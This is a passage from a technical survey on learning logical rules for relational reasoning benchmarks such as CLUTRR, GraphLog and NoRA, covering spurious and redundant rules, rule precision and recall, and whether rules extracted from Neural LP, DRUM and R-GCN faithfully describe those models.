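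Mohsenvand trained the network on two versions of CLUTRR, one with stories of two to four relations and the other with stories of two or three. In its final design, the network learned exactly the 62 benchmark rules in all six runs. After training on stories of two to four relations, it correctly answered all 826 test stories of five to ten relations.

It did worse on the short stories, missing nine of the 222 with two to four relations. In each of those nine, the benchmark's rules derive two different relations. Mohsenvand doesn't print the stories, but one of CLUTRR's odder rules, that the grandmother of a person's child is that person's mother, suggests how this can happen. Suppose a woman's daughter has a father, and he has a mother. If we merge the last two relations first, his mother is the daughter's grandmother, and so, by that rule, the woman's mother. If we merge *daughter, father*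 into *husband* first, his mother is the woman's mother-in-law. As in GraphLog, a program can have exactly the right rules and still give an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

The final design was the fifth. Mohsenvand had already scored four earlier ones on the test stories:

| Design | Extra rules, trained on 2–4 relations | Accuracy | Extra rules, trained on 2–3 relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
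| First | 7,938 | 6.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | 58–72 | 97.5–98.8% | 65–73 | 78.1–80.8% |
| Third | 89–111 | 46.6–62.9% | 10–15 | 95.5–98.7% |
| Fourth | 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 99.2–99.4% |
| Final | 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 99.4% |

The paper's main text suggests that all the earlier designs learned extra rules, but the supplementary notes show that the fourth learned none. The notes give the number of extra rules but don't list them, so we can't tell which are redundant and which are spurious.

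The first design switched on all 8,000 rules, so every pair of relations implied every relation. The network did little better than random guessing among the 20 relations, which would be right 5% of the time.

The second design is a more realistic example of high overall accuracy hiding extra rules. After training on two to four relations, about half of its rules were extra, yet its best run answered 1,035 of the 1,048 test stories correctly (98.8%), only four fewer than the final design, whose list of rules was perfect.

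The same design learned a similar number of extra rules from stories of two and three relations, but its accuracy fell to about 80%. The difference in accuracy must come from which extra rules it learned and how often the test stories required them. Training on four-relation stories may have penalised some false rules that merge two derived relations, which shorter stories can't test. But the third design did much better on the version with shorter training stories, so adding longer ones doesn't reliably help.

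Having few extra rules doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. The third design had only 10 to 15 after training on two and three relations, yet one run scored at most 95.5%. The second design had at least 58 after training on two to four relations, and never scored below 97.5%.

When Mohsenvand let the network run for more rounds, the second design's answers changed in two of three runs on one version of the benchmark. This is another symptom one would expect if extra rules were still producing new conclusions. The final design's answers stayed the same.

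### What the validation stories missed

Researchers normally use validation data, examples kept apart from both training and testing, to choose between designs. CLUTRR's validation stories are only as long as its training stories, and Mohsenvand reports that they didn't reveal the failure. Mohsenvand therefore used the test stories during the design process, looking at the first three designs' test scores before creating the fourth, and scoring the fourth before settling on the final one.

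The result therefore doesn't cleanly test how well the method generalises. A researcher who had only the short stories would have had no obvious reason to reject the second design or even the third. But choosing the best of five designs can't explain how a network picked out the right 62 rules from 8,000 in six separate runs. The experiment is good evidence that CLUTRR's graphs contain enough information to recover the exact list, but much weaker evidence that someone would find a suitable training method without seeing long examples.

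The change that worked fits the argument about derived relations. The final design learns rules only from two-relation stories, in a single round, and then freezes them. With one round, the network can't use its own conclusions as premises, so a false rule about a derived relation can't be reinforced for helping with a longer story. Mohsenvand doesn't test this explanation separately. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), which combines language models with inductive logic programming, similarly learns rules from short CLUTRR chains and uses the longer ones only for evaluation.

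A method like this depends on short examples that cover every true rule. CLUTRR provides them, but a dataset whose shortest paths had three or four relations would not.

### When several paths have to agree

High accuracy on long CLUTRR chains doesn't even show that a system has explicit rules. EpiGNN, which has no rules that a user could read, reached 98% on chains of ten relations in Khalid and Schockaert's main comparison, the same as R5. Researchers have therefore built tests that are difficult in ways other than length.

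Khalid and Schockaert created two benchmarks, one about regions in space and one about intervals in time. In both, knowing how A relates to B and how B relates to C often doesn't determine how A relates to C. For example, if region A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A and C may overlap, touch or be separate. Each path between two entities leaves several possibilities open, and the answer is the one relation that all the paths allow. If one path leaves *overlapping* or *touching*, and another leaves *touching* or *separate*, the regions must be touching.

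A table like R5's, with one head for each body, can't represent such knowledge. Any single relation it stores for *overlaps, overlaps* will be wrong for some regions, so every definite rule about that pair is spurious. These tests also make a false rule easier to detect, because its conclusion must be compatible with the other paths.

Khalid and Schockaert trained on graphs with up to three paths of two to four relations. On the spatial test, the better of their two EpiGNN versions for this task correctly answered 80% of the hardest questions, which had three paths of nine relations. They gave R5 a score of zero on paths of five or more relations because it took over 30 minutes to run.

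### When the evidence is not on any path

Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, go further with NoRA, a benchmark in which some answers depend on facts that aren't on any path between the two entities. One of their examples, slightly simplified, has these facts:

- John is Mary's child.
- John lives in Rome.
- John and Eve go to school together.

The question is how Mary is related to Rome. In NoRA, people with schoolmates are underage, and underage children live in the same place as their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome runs through John and does not include Eve.

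A learner that uses only paths could correctly infer where a parent lives with the rule "a parent lives where their child lives". The rule is spurious because it omits the condition that the child is underage. It would answer correctly for every schoolchild but fail for adults who have moved away. A question about an adult child could expose the error, as could any other case where facts off the path change the answer, but a longer path alone would not.

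Das and colleagues count the off-path facts that a derivation needs. They trained models on problems that need at most two such facts and tested them on problems that need three or more. The best model overall was the Edge Transformer, a neural network that updates its information about each pair of entities through third entities. One version answered 90% of new problems correctly when they were as hard as the training problems, but only 4% of problems that needed more off-path facts. Das and colleagues left out R5 because it can only reason along paths.

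Das and colleagues also found a new case of models answering correctly for the wrong reason. Some NoRA stories contain ambiguous facts, such as that Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul. To resolve these, a model should work through the alternatives and discard any that lead to a contradiction. On problems that require many inference steps for the number of entities involved, the same version of the Edge Transformer scored 79% with ambiguity and only 6% without it, even though the ambiguous problems were supposed to be harder. They found that models were using shortcuts to solve most of the ambiguous problems without reasoning about the ambiguity.

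A wrong answer on such a test doesn't prove that the model has learned wrong rules. Das and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, all of NoRA's rules. It was almost perfect when all the relevant facts were on a path. On problems with three off-path facts and seven inference steps, it got every answer wrong, even though it had the right rules.

The models might also have failed because the training data didn't contain enough information. A second version of the benchmark, NoRA v1.1, addresses this objection by building its test problems from training problems. It joins them by renaming entities and removing facts from one problem that can be derived from another. A model that had learned to combine what it knew could therefore solve every test problem, but the models still struggled with off-path reasoning.

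### Searching for problems that expose a model

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what makes a problem hard. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) suggests that the usual choices can be misleading. In its experiments, language models' accuracy depended less on the size of the input than on how many relations they had to combine at once. CLUTRR hardly varies this number, since each of its rules combines two relations however long the story is.

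In *Project Auto-World* (2026), language models write programs that generate family graphs under NoRA's rules, and a search keeps the programs whose problems an Edge Transformer most often gets wrong. None of the graphs has more than eight entities, so their size can't explain the errors.

In one of the project's cross-tests, an Edge Transformer was trained on graphs that a generator had built from a few family templates. It answered 98% of new questions from the same generator correctly, but its accuracy on graphs from eight other generators was between 1% and 26%. The same rules governed all nine sets of graphs, so despite its 98% score, the model had evidently not learned the benchmark's rules. Edge Transformers don't produce a list of rules, so we can't point to a spurious one.

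Das and colleagues' measures of difficulty explained only part of the errors. One problem has just five entities and no off-path facts by their count, yet every model in that analysis got it wrong. To establish that one person is another's grandfather, a model first has to derive that somebody in the story is female. The count omits this off-path fact because the story doesn't state it.

Training on a mixture of sources helped. The project trained an Edge Transformer on problems from 13 sources, then added problems from a further search against that model. The resulting model answered 86–87% of the problems from four earlier searches correctly. But its accuracy was 57% on graphs generated by another method, which a coding agent that could run its own experiments had found.

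## Comparing learned rules with the ground truth

In Mohsenvand's experiment, a network with about half its rules absent from the ground truth scored nearly as well as one whose rules matched it exactly. We have to examine the rules to tell such networks apart. CLUTRR and GraphLog publish their rules, so we can compare them with the rules a model learns. Some extra rules may follow from the ground truth, and we have to identify those before we call the rest spurious.

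### Testing whether an extra rule is redundant

The test has three steps:

1. Replace each variable in the rule's body with a fresh constant, meaning a made-up name that appears nowhere else.
2. Treat the result as a small graph and apply the ground-truth rules until nothing new follows.
3. Look for the rule's head, with the same names filled in. If it is there, the rule is redundant. If not, the ground truth doesn't imply the rule.

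The earlier example "grandson ← son, brother, son" is redundant because the listed rules already derive its head from its body. If b is a's son, c is b's brother and d is c's son, then "son ← son, brother" makes c a son of a, and "grandson ← son, son" makes d a grandson of a.

R5 uses the rule "daughter ← granddaughter, aunt" in one of the CLUTRR derivations printed by Lu and colleagues. The facts in its body are that b is a's granddaughter and c is b's aunt. The list doesn't imply this rule, because the only listed rule with a grandchild first in its body needs a sibling next. R5 still reached the right answer because the path in that question also included the granddaughter's mother. By the listed rules, the aunt is this mother's sister and therefore the grandmother's daughter. The learned rule leaves the mother out, so it also applies to aunts on the father's side.

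The test is valid for every possible graph. Any graph that satisfies the rule's body contains a copy of the test facts, so a derivation that works for the made-up names also works in that graph. If the head isn't derived, the test graph is a case where the rule adds a new conclusion.

A rule with two relations in its body allows only one merge, so the ground-truth list implies the rule only if it contains that exact rule. R5 stores only rules of this kind, so its extra rules about known relations can't be redundant unless the ground truth also includes rules for reversing relations.

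Whether the learned rule "father ← mother, husband" is redundant depends on whether reversing relations counts as part of the ground truth. CLUTRR's list has no rule for a parent followed by a spouse, but it does include the rule that a spouse's child is one's own child. Suppose b is a's mother and c is b's husband. Reversing these relations makes b the wife of c and a the child of b, so by the listed rule a is c's child. Reversing that result makes c the father of a. The 16 rules printed by Sinha and colleagues don't include any statements about reversal, but the rule knowledge that Jwa and colleagues use for CLUTRR does.

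### Rule recall and rule precision

Let $G$ be the set of ground-truth rules and $L$ the set of learned rules. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|L|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is high only if both are high.

Suppose the ground truth has 20 rules, and a learner returns 25 rules that include 19 of them. Here are its scores, along with those of the same learner after it picks up another 75 spurious rules:

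| | 25 learned rules | 100 learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Precision | 19/25 = 0.76 | 19/100 = 0.19 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

Adding spurious rules can't lower recall, because it doesn't remove any matches or change the number of ground-truth rules. With 20 relations, a learner could return all 8,000 possible two-relation rules. If the ground truth consists of 20 of those rules, the learner would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.0025.

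R5 can't go that far, since its table has room for only one head per body. But 20 relations form 400 ordered pairs, so a table with all 20 true rules could still contain 380 extra ones, for a precision of 0.05. (In such a table, a false rule can also take the place of a true rule with the same body. That does lower recall, because the true rule is gone.)

Precision counts redundant and spurious rules equally as errors. If two of the six extra rules in the first column were redundant, precision would still be 0.76, even though 21 of the 25 rules (84%) would follow from the ground truth. The redundancy test allows both figures to be reported.

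### R5's results on GraphLog

Lu and colleagues reported recall because earlier work had shown that learned rules improved predictions without checking whether the rules were exhaustive. They compared R5 with conditional theorem provers, the neural theorem provers of Minervini and colleagues, which learn to select the rules to try at each step of a proof. These are the results for six of the ten GraphLog worlds they used:

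| World | Provers' accuracy | Provers' recall | R5's accuracy | R5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.80 | 0.755 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 0.789 | 0.85 | 0.947 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.553 | 0.85 | 0.803 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 0.581 | 0.95 | 0.841 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.545 | 0.70 | 0.671 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.533 | 0.85 | 0.687 | 0.90 |

R5 had higher recall and accuracy than the provers in all ten worlds, but high recall didn't guarantee high accuracy for either system. R5 learned every ground-truth rule in World 2 and World 17, yet it got about 25% of the answers wrong in World 2 and about 5% in World 17. Missing rules can't explain that difference. The provers recovered more rules in World 32 than in World 17, but their answers were far less accurate in World 32.

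The merge order is part of the explanation, as it had a large effect in World 2 when Lu and colleagues removed R5's network. R5 also sometimes returns no known relation. In a separate experiment on World 32, it answered 89.9% of the questions correctly, gave no known relation for 8.5%, and gave a wrong relation for only 1.6%. On a new dataset with paths of up to 15 relations, it answered 59% correctly, gave no known relation for 26%, and gave a wrong relation for 15%. An extra rule can cause either kind of failure, because a false intermediate relation may lead to a wrong answer or to a pair that has no rule.

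Recall dropped when the training data had no short examples. Lu and colleagues generated a dataset whose training paths had three to five relations, so no example directly showed a two-relation rule. On this dataset, R5 had a recall of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.446, compared with 0.30 and 0.359 for the provers.

Lu and colleagues print the extra rule r5 ← r8, r18 but don't report precision, so a reader can't tell whether R5 learned one extra rule in that world or hundreds. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, which introduced the system NCRL, also leaves out precision, giving only accuracy and recall when it compares NCRL with R5, the provers and another learner called RLogic on GraphLog. In World 2, NCRL had a recall of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.774, slightly above R5's.

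NCRL scores every candidate rule and the user keeps the top $k$, so its precision would also depend on $k$. If the top 20 contain 17 of 20 true rules, recall and precision are both 0.85. If the top 40 contain all 20, recall rises to 1.0 and precision falls to 0.5. Recall reported without $k$ therefore doesn't show how many of the kept rules are spurious.

The three worked CLUTRR derivations in Lu and colleagues' appendix use ten different rules over 12 steps. Eight of these rules, once translated into CLUTRR's gender-neutral terms, are on the ground-truth list. The other two are "a husband's sister is a sister" and "a granddaughter's aunt is a daughter". All three derivations still reach the correct answer. Ten rules from examples the researchers chose can't give a reliable estimate of R5's precision, but they show that it was below 1 on CLUTRR.

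### Comparing the derived facts

Two lists of rules can look different and derive the same facts, so it can be fairer to compare the facts. RuDaS, the dataset generator by Cornelio and Thost, comes with tools for this. They apply both the ground-truth rules $R$ and the learned rules $R'$ to the same starting facts. Let $I(R)$ and $I(R')$ be the new facts that each set derives. The Herbrand distance is the number of facts that only one of them derives:

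$$h_d = |I(R) \cup I(R')| - |I(R) \cap I(R')|$$

Since this number grows with the size of the dataset, RuDaS also includes two normalised scores:

$$\text{H-accuracy} = 1 - \frac{h_d}{u}, \qquad \text{H-score} = \frac{|I(R) \cap I(R')|}{|I(R) \cup I(R')|}$$

Here $u$ is the number of all possible facts, true or false.

Suppose the ground truth derives 10 facts and the learned rules derive 12, with 8 in common. The distance is 2 + 4 = 6, and the H-score is 8/14 = 0.57. If there are 100 entities and 10 relations, there are 100,000 possible facts, and H-accuracy is 0.99994. A learner that found no rules would have an H-accuracy of 0.9999. Cornelio and Thost warn that H-accuracy means little for this reason and propose the H-score as a better measure.

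The H-score penalises false conclusions, but only those that the learned rules produce from the chosen starting facts. In a footnote, Cornelio and Thost give an example with even numbers. The ground-truth rule is that a number two above an even number is even. A learner might instead find the reverse, that a number two below an even number is even. This reversed rule is true of numbers, but the ground truth doesn't imply it.

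Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10, and 0 and 10 are given as even. The true rule counts up from 0 and derives that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even. The reversed rule counts down from 10 and derives the same four facts. The distance is therefore zero and the H-score is 1, so neither measure detects the spurious rule. If only 0 is given as even, the true rule derives five facts, the reversed rule derives none, and the H-score is 0. The redundancy test doesn't depend on the starting facts in this way because it builds a separate graph for each rule.

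RuDaS also compares the rules directly, using a measure called the R-score. For each true rule, it finds the most similar learned rule with the same head and measures the distance between them, from 0 to 1. The R-score is 1 minus the average of these distances. Like recall, it can't fall when a learner adds spurious rules, because an extra rule can't increase the distance to the closest match.

### Results on complete, incomplete and noisy data

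Cornelio and Thost tested four systems: FOIL, a rule learner from 1990; AMIE+, a later version of the rule miner AMIE; Neural LP; and a neural theorem prover. They used 144 small datasets. A third of these were complete, a third lacked some of the facts that follow from the rules, and a third had noise as well. The noise consisted of irrelevant facts that had been added and relevant ones that had been removed. These are the average H-scores:

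| System | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| AMIE+ | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Neural LP | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

FOIL did best on complete data but lost most of its advantage when facts were missing, because it treats every missing fact as false. Cornelio and Thost describe the two neural systems as robust to noise, but these systems' scores were already so low that noise could hardly have made them worse.

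These results are now mainly of historical interest. They were also partly due to the choice of rules, since Neural LP can represent only chain rules and many RuDaS rules have other shapes. The theorem prover had the advantage of templates with the right shapes, but Cornelio and Thost accepted every rule it returned, while keeping only the high-scoring rules from AMIE+ and Neural LP.

A separate comparison on 120 datasets shows how much the choice of measure matters. These precision and recall figures refer to derived facts, not rules:

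| System | H-accuracy | H-score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| AMIE+ | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Neural LP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

AMIE+ has the lowest H-accuracy and the highest H-score. It derived most of the correct facts but also many wrong ones, while FOIL derived few of either. The neural theorem prover would rank second on recall alone, even though about 90% of the facts it derived were wrong.

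### Errors in the benchmarks

All these measures assume that the ground truth is correct. But GraphLog's labels can conflict with its own rules, as in the question that R5 answered with r18. CLUTRR's rules derive two answers for at least nine stories, and its stories also contain errors.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, found many of these errors by accident. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to turn each story into facts, and a logic program with handwritten rules to derive the answer. Because the steps are separate, they could trace a wrong answer to its source. On the original CLUTRR, the system's accuracy was between 67% and 83%, depending on the type of story. They attribute the wrong answers mostly to faulty story templates and to family graphs that violate common sense.

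They then generated 400 new questions with a corrected version of CLUTRR's code. The system answered 363 correctly and got 21 wrong because it misread the stories. The other 16 answers were marked wrong because of errors in the data. In one of these stories, Bruno is labeled as Maryann's uncle, but a sentence added as a distraction describes him as her son. Rule learners that work from the underlying family graphs avoid errors in the text, but not errors in the graphs themselves.

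Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 answers on StepGame, a benchmark about the positions of objects, and found that 107 of the labels were wrong. A system trained on StepGame beat theirs on the shortest problems, and they argue that it did so by learning to repeat the errors.

### What real kinship leaves open

Even without such mistakes, CLUTRR's answers follow its own conventions. Sinha and colleagues call their list of rules "logically sound" and explain that they chose deterministic rules to avoid ambiguity. Going through the 16 rules and counting half-siblings as siblings, but not stepchildren as children, gives the following:

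| How the rule fares in real families | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 7 | A parent's sister is an aunt |
| Can fail with half-siblings or stepchildren | 7 | A sister's mother is a mother |
| Can fail even without them | 2 | A child's aunt is a sister |

The other rule in the last row is that a child's grandmother is a mother. Both fail for relatives on the other parent's side.

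Some combinations of relations have no single correct head. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* gives the example of an aunt's sister, who may be another aunt or the person's mother. CLUTRR's list has no rule for this pair, so a learner that picks either answer adds an extra rule that is right for some families and wrong for others.

Jwa and colleagues estimate that about 47% of the questions in their CLUTRR test allow a different answer if one considers step-relatives or in-laws. In their main comparison, on 264 of the test questions, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the benchmark's rules. When the prompt also allowed it to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, it answered only 44.7% correctly. Adding the rules to that prompt raised its accuracy to 89.0%. Probably, GPT-5 can guess the answer CLUTRR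 counts as correct, but it often declines to answer when allowed to, because real family relationships permit more than one answer. The rules may also have helped it reason, so resolving ambiguity may not explain the whole increase.

The same problem affects how we judge R5's rules. In one derivation, R5 has to find how Evelyn is related to Jason from the path *wife, daughter, aunt*. It first merges *wife, daughter* into *daughter*, and then *daughter, aunt* into *sister*, which is the official answer. The second step uses the listed rule about a child's aunt, so it counts towards R5's recall and precision. The rule that a granddaughter's aunt is a daughter fails for the same reason, but it lowers precision.

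## Whether a learned rule explains the model's answers

R5's rule that a husband's sister is a sister is false in real families, but it is still a correct account of how R5 answered the question about Cristina and Jeff. Comparing rules with the ground truth can't settle whether a rule explains an answer. For that, we need to know whether the rule describes what the model computes, which is a separate question from whether the rule is true. All four combinations are possible:

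| | Describes the model | Does not describe the model |
|---|---|---|
| True of the domain | Research assistants are graduate students | If relation R holds between two entities, so does relation S (a rule used to generate the data) |
| False of the domain | Everything is a publication | A patient has every disease that their symptoms can indicate |

Both rules in the left column come from networks trained on artificial data about universities. Morris and Horrocks (2025) proved in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that those networks follow them on every input. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) used rules of the same kind as the one about R and S to create training data. Their network reached 99.66% accuracy on such data, but they proved that it breaks each of the rules on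 at least one input.

The disease rule comes from an invented example in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024). Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with a flu patient. The model predicts only flu. A doctor who assumed the disease rule described the model's reasoning would wrongly expect the model to predict tuberculosis as well.

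### Soundness and completeness for a model

A derivation displayed by R5 shows how it reached one answer, but a general explanation of the model would have to hold for every input. R5 doesn't always draw every conclusion its rules allow. On the GraphLog path r8, r15, r8, r4, its table supported both r5 and r18, but R5 returned only r18.

In 2022, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, made this requirement precise for Neural LP. Let $D$ be any input graph, $T_M(D)$ the facts that the model $M$ predicts from it, and $T_R(D)$ the facts that the rules $R$ derive when applied once. Then

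$$R \text{ is sound for } M \text{ if } T_R(D) \subseteq T_M(D) \text{ for every } D$$

$$R \text{ is complete for } M \text{ if } T_M(D) \subseteq T_R(D) \text{ for every } D$$

They call a rule set faithful if it is both. Before their paper, researchers often claimed that extracted rules explained a model, but usually judged the rules only by reading them.

If a displayed rule is sound, the model will predict the head whenever the body holds. The rule may not be the only reason for a particular prediction, though, since other facts in the graph might have been enough on their own. If a rule set is complete, the model won't predict any fact that the rules don't derive. A sound and complete rule set can still contain rules that are absent from the ground truth.

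### Why Neural LP's rules can fail both tests

When Neural LP scores a possible fact, it adds a rule's confidence once for every path that matches the rule's body. Its predictions can therefore depend on the number of matching paths, whereas an ordinary rule needs only one to apply.

Suppose that the model has learned a single rule, "acquaintance ← friend, friend", with a confidence of 0.5, and that it predicts any fact with a score above 0.75. We ask whether Dan is Anna's acquaintance in two graphs:

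| | Anna's friends who have Dan as a friend | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | Ben | 0.5 | no |
| Graph 2 | Ben and Cleo | 1.0 | yes |

To extract rules, the user chooses a minimum confidence. At 0.4, the extracted program contains the friend rule, which derives that Dan is Anna's acquaintance in both graphs. The model doesn't predict this in Graph 1, so the program is unsound. At 0.75, the program is empty, but the model still predicts the fact in Graph 2, so the program is incomplete.

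Setting the minimum confidence at or above the model's prediction threshold guarantees soundness. A single match of any extracted rule is then enough to put a fact over the threshold, and other paths can't lower the score because Neural LP's weights are never negative.

No such choice guarantees completeness. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove the stronger result that for some Neural LP models, no set of ordinary rules is faithful. The friend example shows why. If a faithful set existed, it would have to derive the acquaintance fact in Graph 2. Merging Ben and Cleo into one person turns Graph 2 into Graph 1. An ordinary rule can't require two of its variables to stand for different people, so any rule that applied before the merge still applies after it. (If a rule mentions Cleo by name, we can repeat the argument with a name that no rule mentions.) The rules would therefore derive the fact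 in Graph 1 too, where the model doesn't predict it.

Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmarks and extracted every rule whose confidence exceeded the prediction threshold. On the eight benchmarks built from Freebase or NELL (a knowledge graph compiled from web pages), the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts the model predicted. On the four WN18RR benchmarks, they typically derived 5% to 30%.

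They trace part of this gap to the rules' low confidences. With bodies of up to three relations, a rule's confidence is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and $0.5^7$ is about 0.008. Few rules can exceed a threshold of 0.01 alone, but many small contributions can add up to more than that. The user can rely on the rules that clear the threshold, but most predictions have no such rule to explain them.

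### Using only the best path

Tena Cucala and colleagues fix this with max-Neural-LP, which replaces the sums in Neural LP with maximums, so that a fact's score comes from its single best path. In the friend example, the score is 0.5 in both graphs, so the model predicts nothing in either. A fact's score now exceeds the threshold only if some rule with enough confidence derives the fact, so the usual extraction method returns a faithful program.

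The change did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural LP (measured here on predicted facts instead of rules) on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and its score was 0.2 percentage points lower on the other. But Neural LP was a weak baseline, with a best F1 score of 47% on any of these benchmarks, and a stronger model could lose more accuracy from such a change.

### The cost of faithful rules for DRUM

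DRUM, which adds up several products to avoid Neural LP's mixed rules, also counts paths. Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM model that diagnoses Alice with flu if and only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. The ordinary rule "diagnosis ← contact, diagnosis" would be unsound for this model, because it needs only one patient. But a rule can require two if we allow it to state that they are different people:

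$$\text{diagnosis}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{contact}(X,Z_1),\ \text{diagnosis}(Z_1,Y),\ \text{contact}(X,Z_2),\ \text{diagnosis}(Z_2,Y),\ Z_1 \neq Z_2$$

Wang and colleagues prove that rules of this extended kind can represent any DRUM model exactly. Their algorithm calculates how much each path adds to the score, then lists the smallest combinations of paths that exceed the threshold and turns each one into a rule. If the threshold is 1.5, and one kind of path adds 1 and another adds 0.5, these combinations are two paths of the first kind, one of the first and two of the second, and four of the second.

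There are soon too many combinations to check. The Family dataset has 12 relations, and DRUM can follow each one in both directions, which gives 24 possible bodies of one relation and 576 of two. If a rule can require each one-relation body at most once and each two-relation body at most twice, there are $2^{24} \times 3^{576}$ combinations, or about $10^{282}$.

One practical alternative is to explain only the model's predictions on a particular graph. For each predicted fact, Wang and colleagues' second algorithm collects the paths between the fact's two entities and turns them into a rule. Every rule is sound for the model on all graphs, and together the rules derive all the model's predictions on the given graph. They may miss predictions on other graphs, so a user can't treat them as a complete description of the model.

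The other alternative is to restrict the model. SMDRUM no longer counts paths of the same kind, but it can still combine evidence from different products. MMDRUM relies on the single best path, like max-Neural-LP. Faithful extraction from SMDRUM can still take exponential time, while for MMDRUM it took under three minutes on every benchmark tested. These are the F1 scores on four of the 13 benchmarks:

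| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4% | 81.4% | 31.9% |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 75.6% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| FB15k-237 (from Freebase), version 2 | 56.7% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Family | 89.4% | 90.1% | 93.1% |

How much performance a user loses by requiring a faithful explanation depends heavily on the data. On the first NELL benchmark, the user would lose most of DRUM's performance, whereas on Family the restricted model outperformed DRUM. Keeping DRUM and extracting rules with its original method isn't a good substitute, because those rules covered less than 7% of its predictions in Wang and colleagues' tests.

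MMDRUM's rules for Family also show that a faithful rule can be false. One of its ten highest-scoring rules is that a brother's brother is a brother. If Carl and Dan are brothers and the graph records the relation in both directions, the rule derives that Carl is his own brother. Since the extraction is faithful, the model must predict this too, so a user who spots the mistake in the rule has also found a mistake in the model.

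### Accurate graph networks without a single sound rule

Morris and colleagues checked whether any rules are sound for R-GCN, the graph neural network that Lu and colleagues combined with R5. The version they studied adds up weighted messages from an entity's neighbours. Some weights are negative, so adding a fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction, which never happens with an ordinary rule.

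Suppose a simple network gives a person 3 points for having an employer, subtracts 0.5 points for each university they attend, and labels them as employed if the total is at least 1. The rule "anyone with an employer is employed" describes the network correctly for most people. But a person with an employer and five universities scores only 0.5. The rule is unsound because it applies to this person, but the network doesn't label them as employed.

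Morris and colleagues' proof generalises this trick:

1. Take any rule and build a small graph that contains just the facts in its body.
2. Find a chain of relations through which additional entities lower the network's score for the head.
3. Attach that chain to the entity in the rule's head, and add copies of the entity at its far end until the score falls below the threshold.
4. The facts in the body are still there, so the rule derives its head, but the network no longer predicts it.

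The second step depends only on the network's weights and on which fact it is predicting, so one suitable chain excludes every rule with that head, however long the body. Morris and colleagues searched for these chains by trying 1,000 random combinations of relations and entity labels for each trained network.

They then trained R-GCNs on six datasets made by adding the consequences of known rules to existing knowledge graphs. Most of the rules were very simple, such as "if R holds from X to Y, it also holds from Y to X". The networks' average accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.7%. For every network, the search found a harmful chain for every relation, which proves that no rule, not even the known rules used to make the datasets, was sound for any of them.

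The networks may still have followed those rules on ordinary graphs, because soundness requires agreement on every possible graph. The counterexamples may need far more copies of an entity than any real graph would contain, so a network could fail this test and still agree with a rule on all the data its users will ever have. Morris and colleagues suggest studying weaker definitions of soundness in future work. Until someone supplies one, users can't infer that an accurate R-GCN will follow a rule on a new graph just because the rule is true.

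### What altered training changes

Setting every negative weight to zero after each training step prevents new facts from cancelling predictions. With this change, between 52% and 100% of the known rules were sound on the same six datasets. Accuracy rose on five of the datasets and fell by only 0.1 percentage points on the other.

The results were different when the data contained rules with exceptions, such as "if R holds from X to Y, then T does too, unless Y has an S relation to something". A network needs negative weights to represent the exception. Morris and colleagues compared standard training with several degrees of restriction. In the intermediate versions, they set small weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the network's outputs could no longer fall when someone added facts. This table gives the results for one dataset that mixed both kinds of rule:

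| Training | Accuracy | Known rules without exceptions that became sound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs protected | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% protected | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% protected | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Here each gain in soundness came with a loss of accuracy, but removing negative weights improved accuracy on all three standard benchmarks tested. Removing them is reasonable if the domain has few exceptions. If exceptions matter, a network without negative weights may be easier to explain partly because it can't represent those exceptions.

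### The rule that everything is a publication

Many graph networks average the messages from an entity's neighbours instead of adding them. New facts can then lower a score even if no weight is negative. If Maria advises only one person, a doctoral student, the average for "is a doctoral student" among the people she advises is 1. That average falls to 0.01 if she also advises 99 people without that label.

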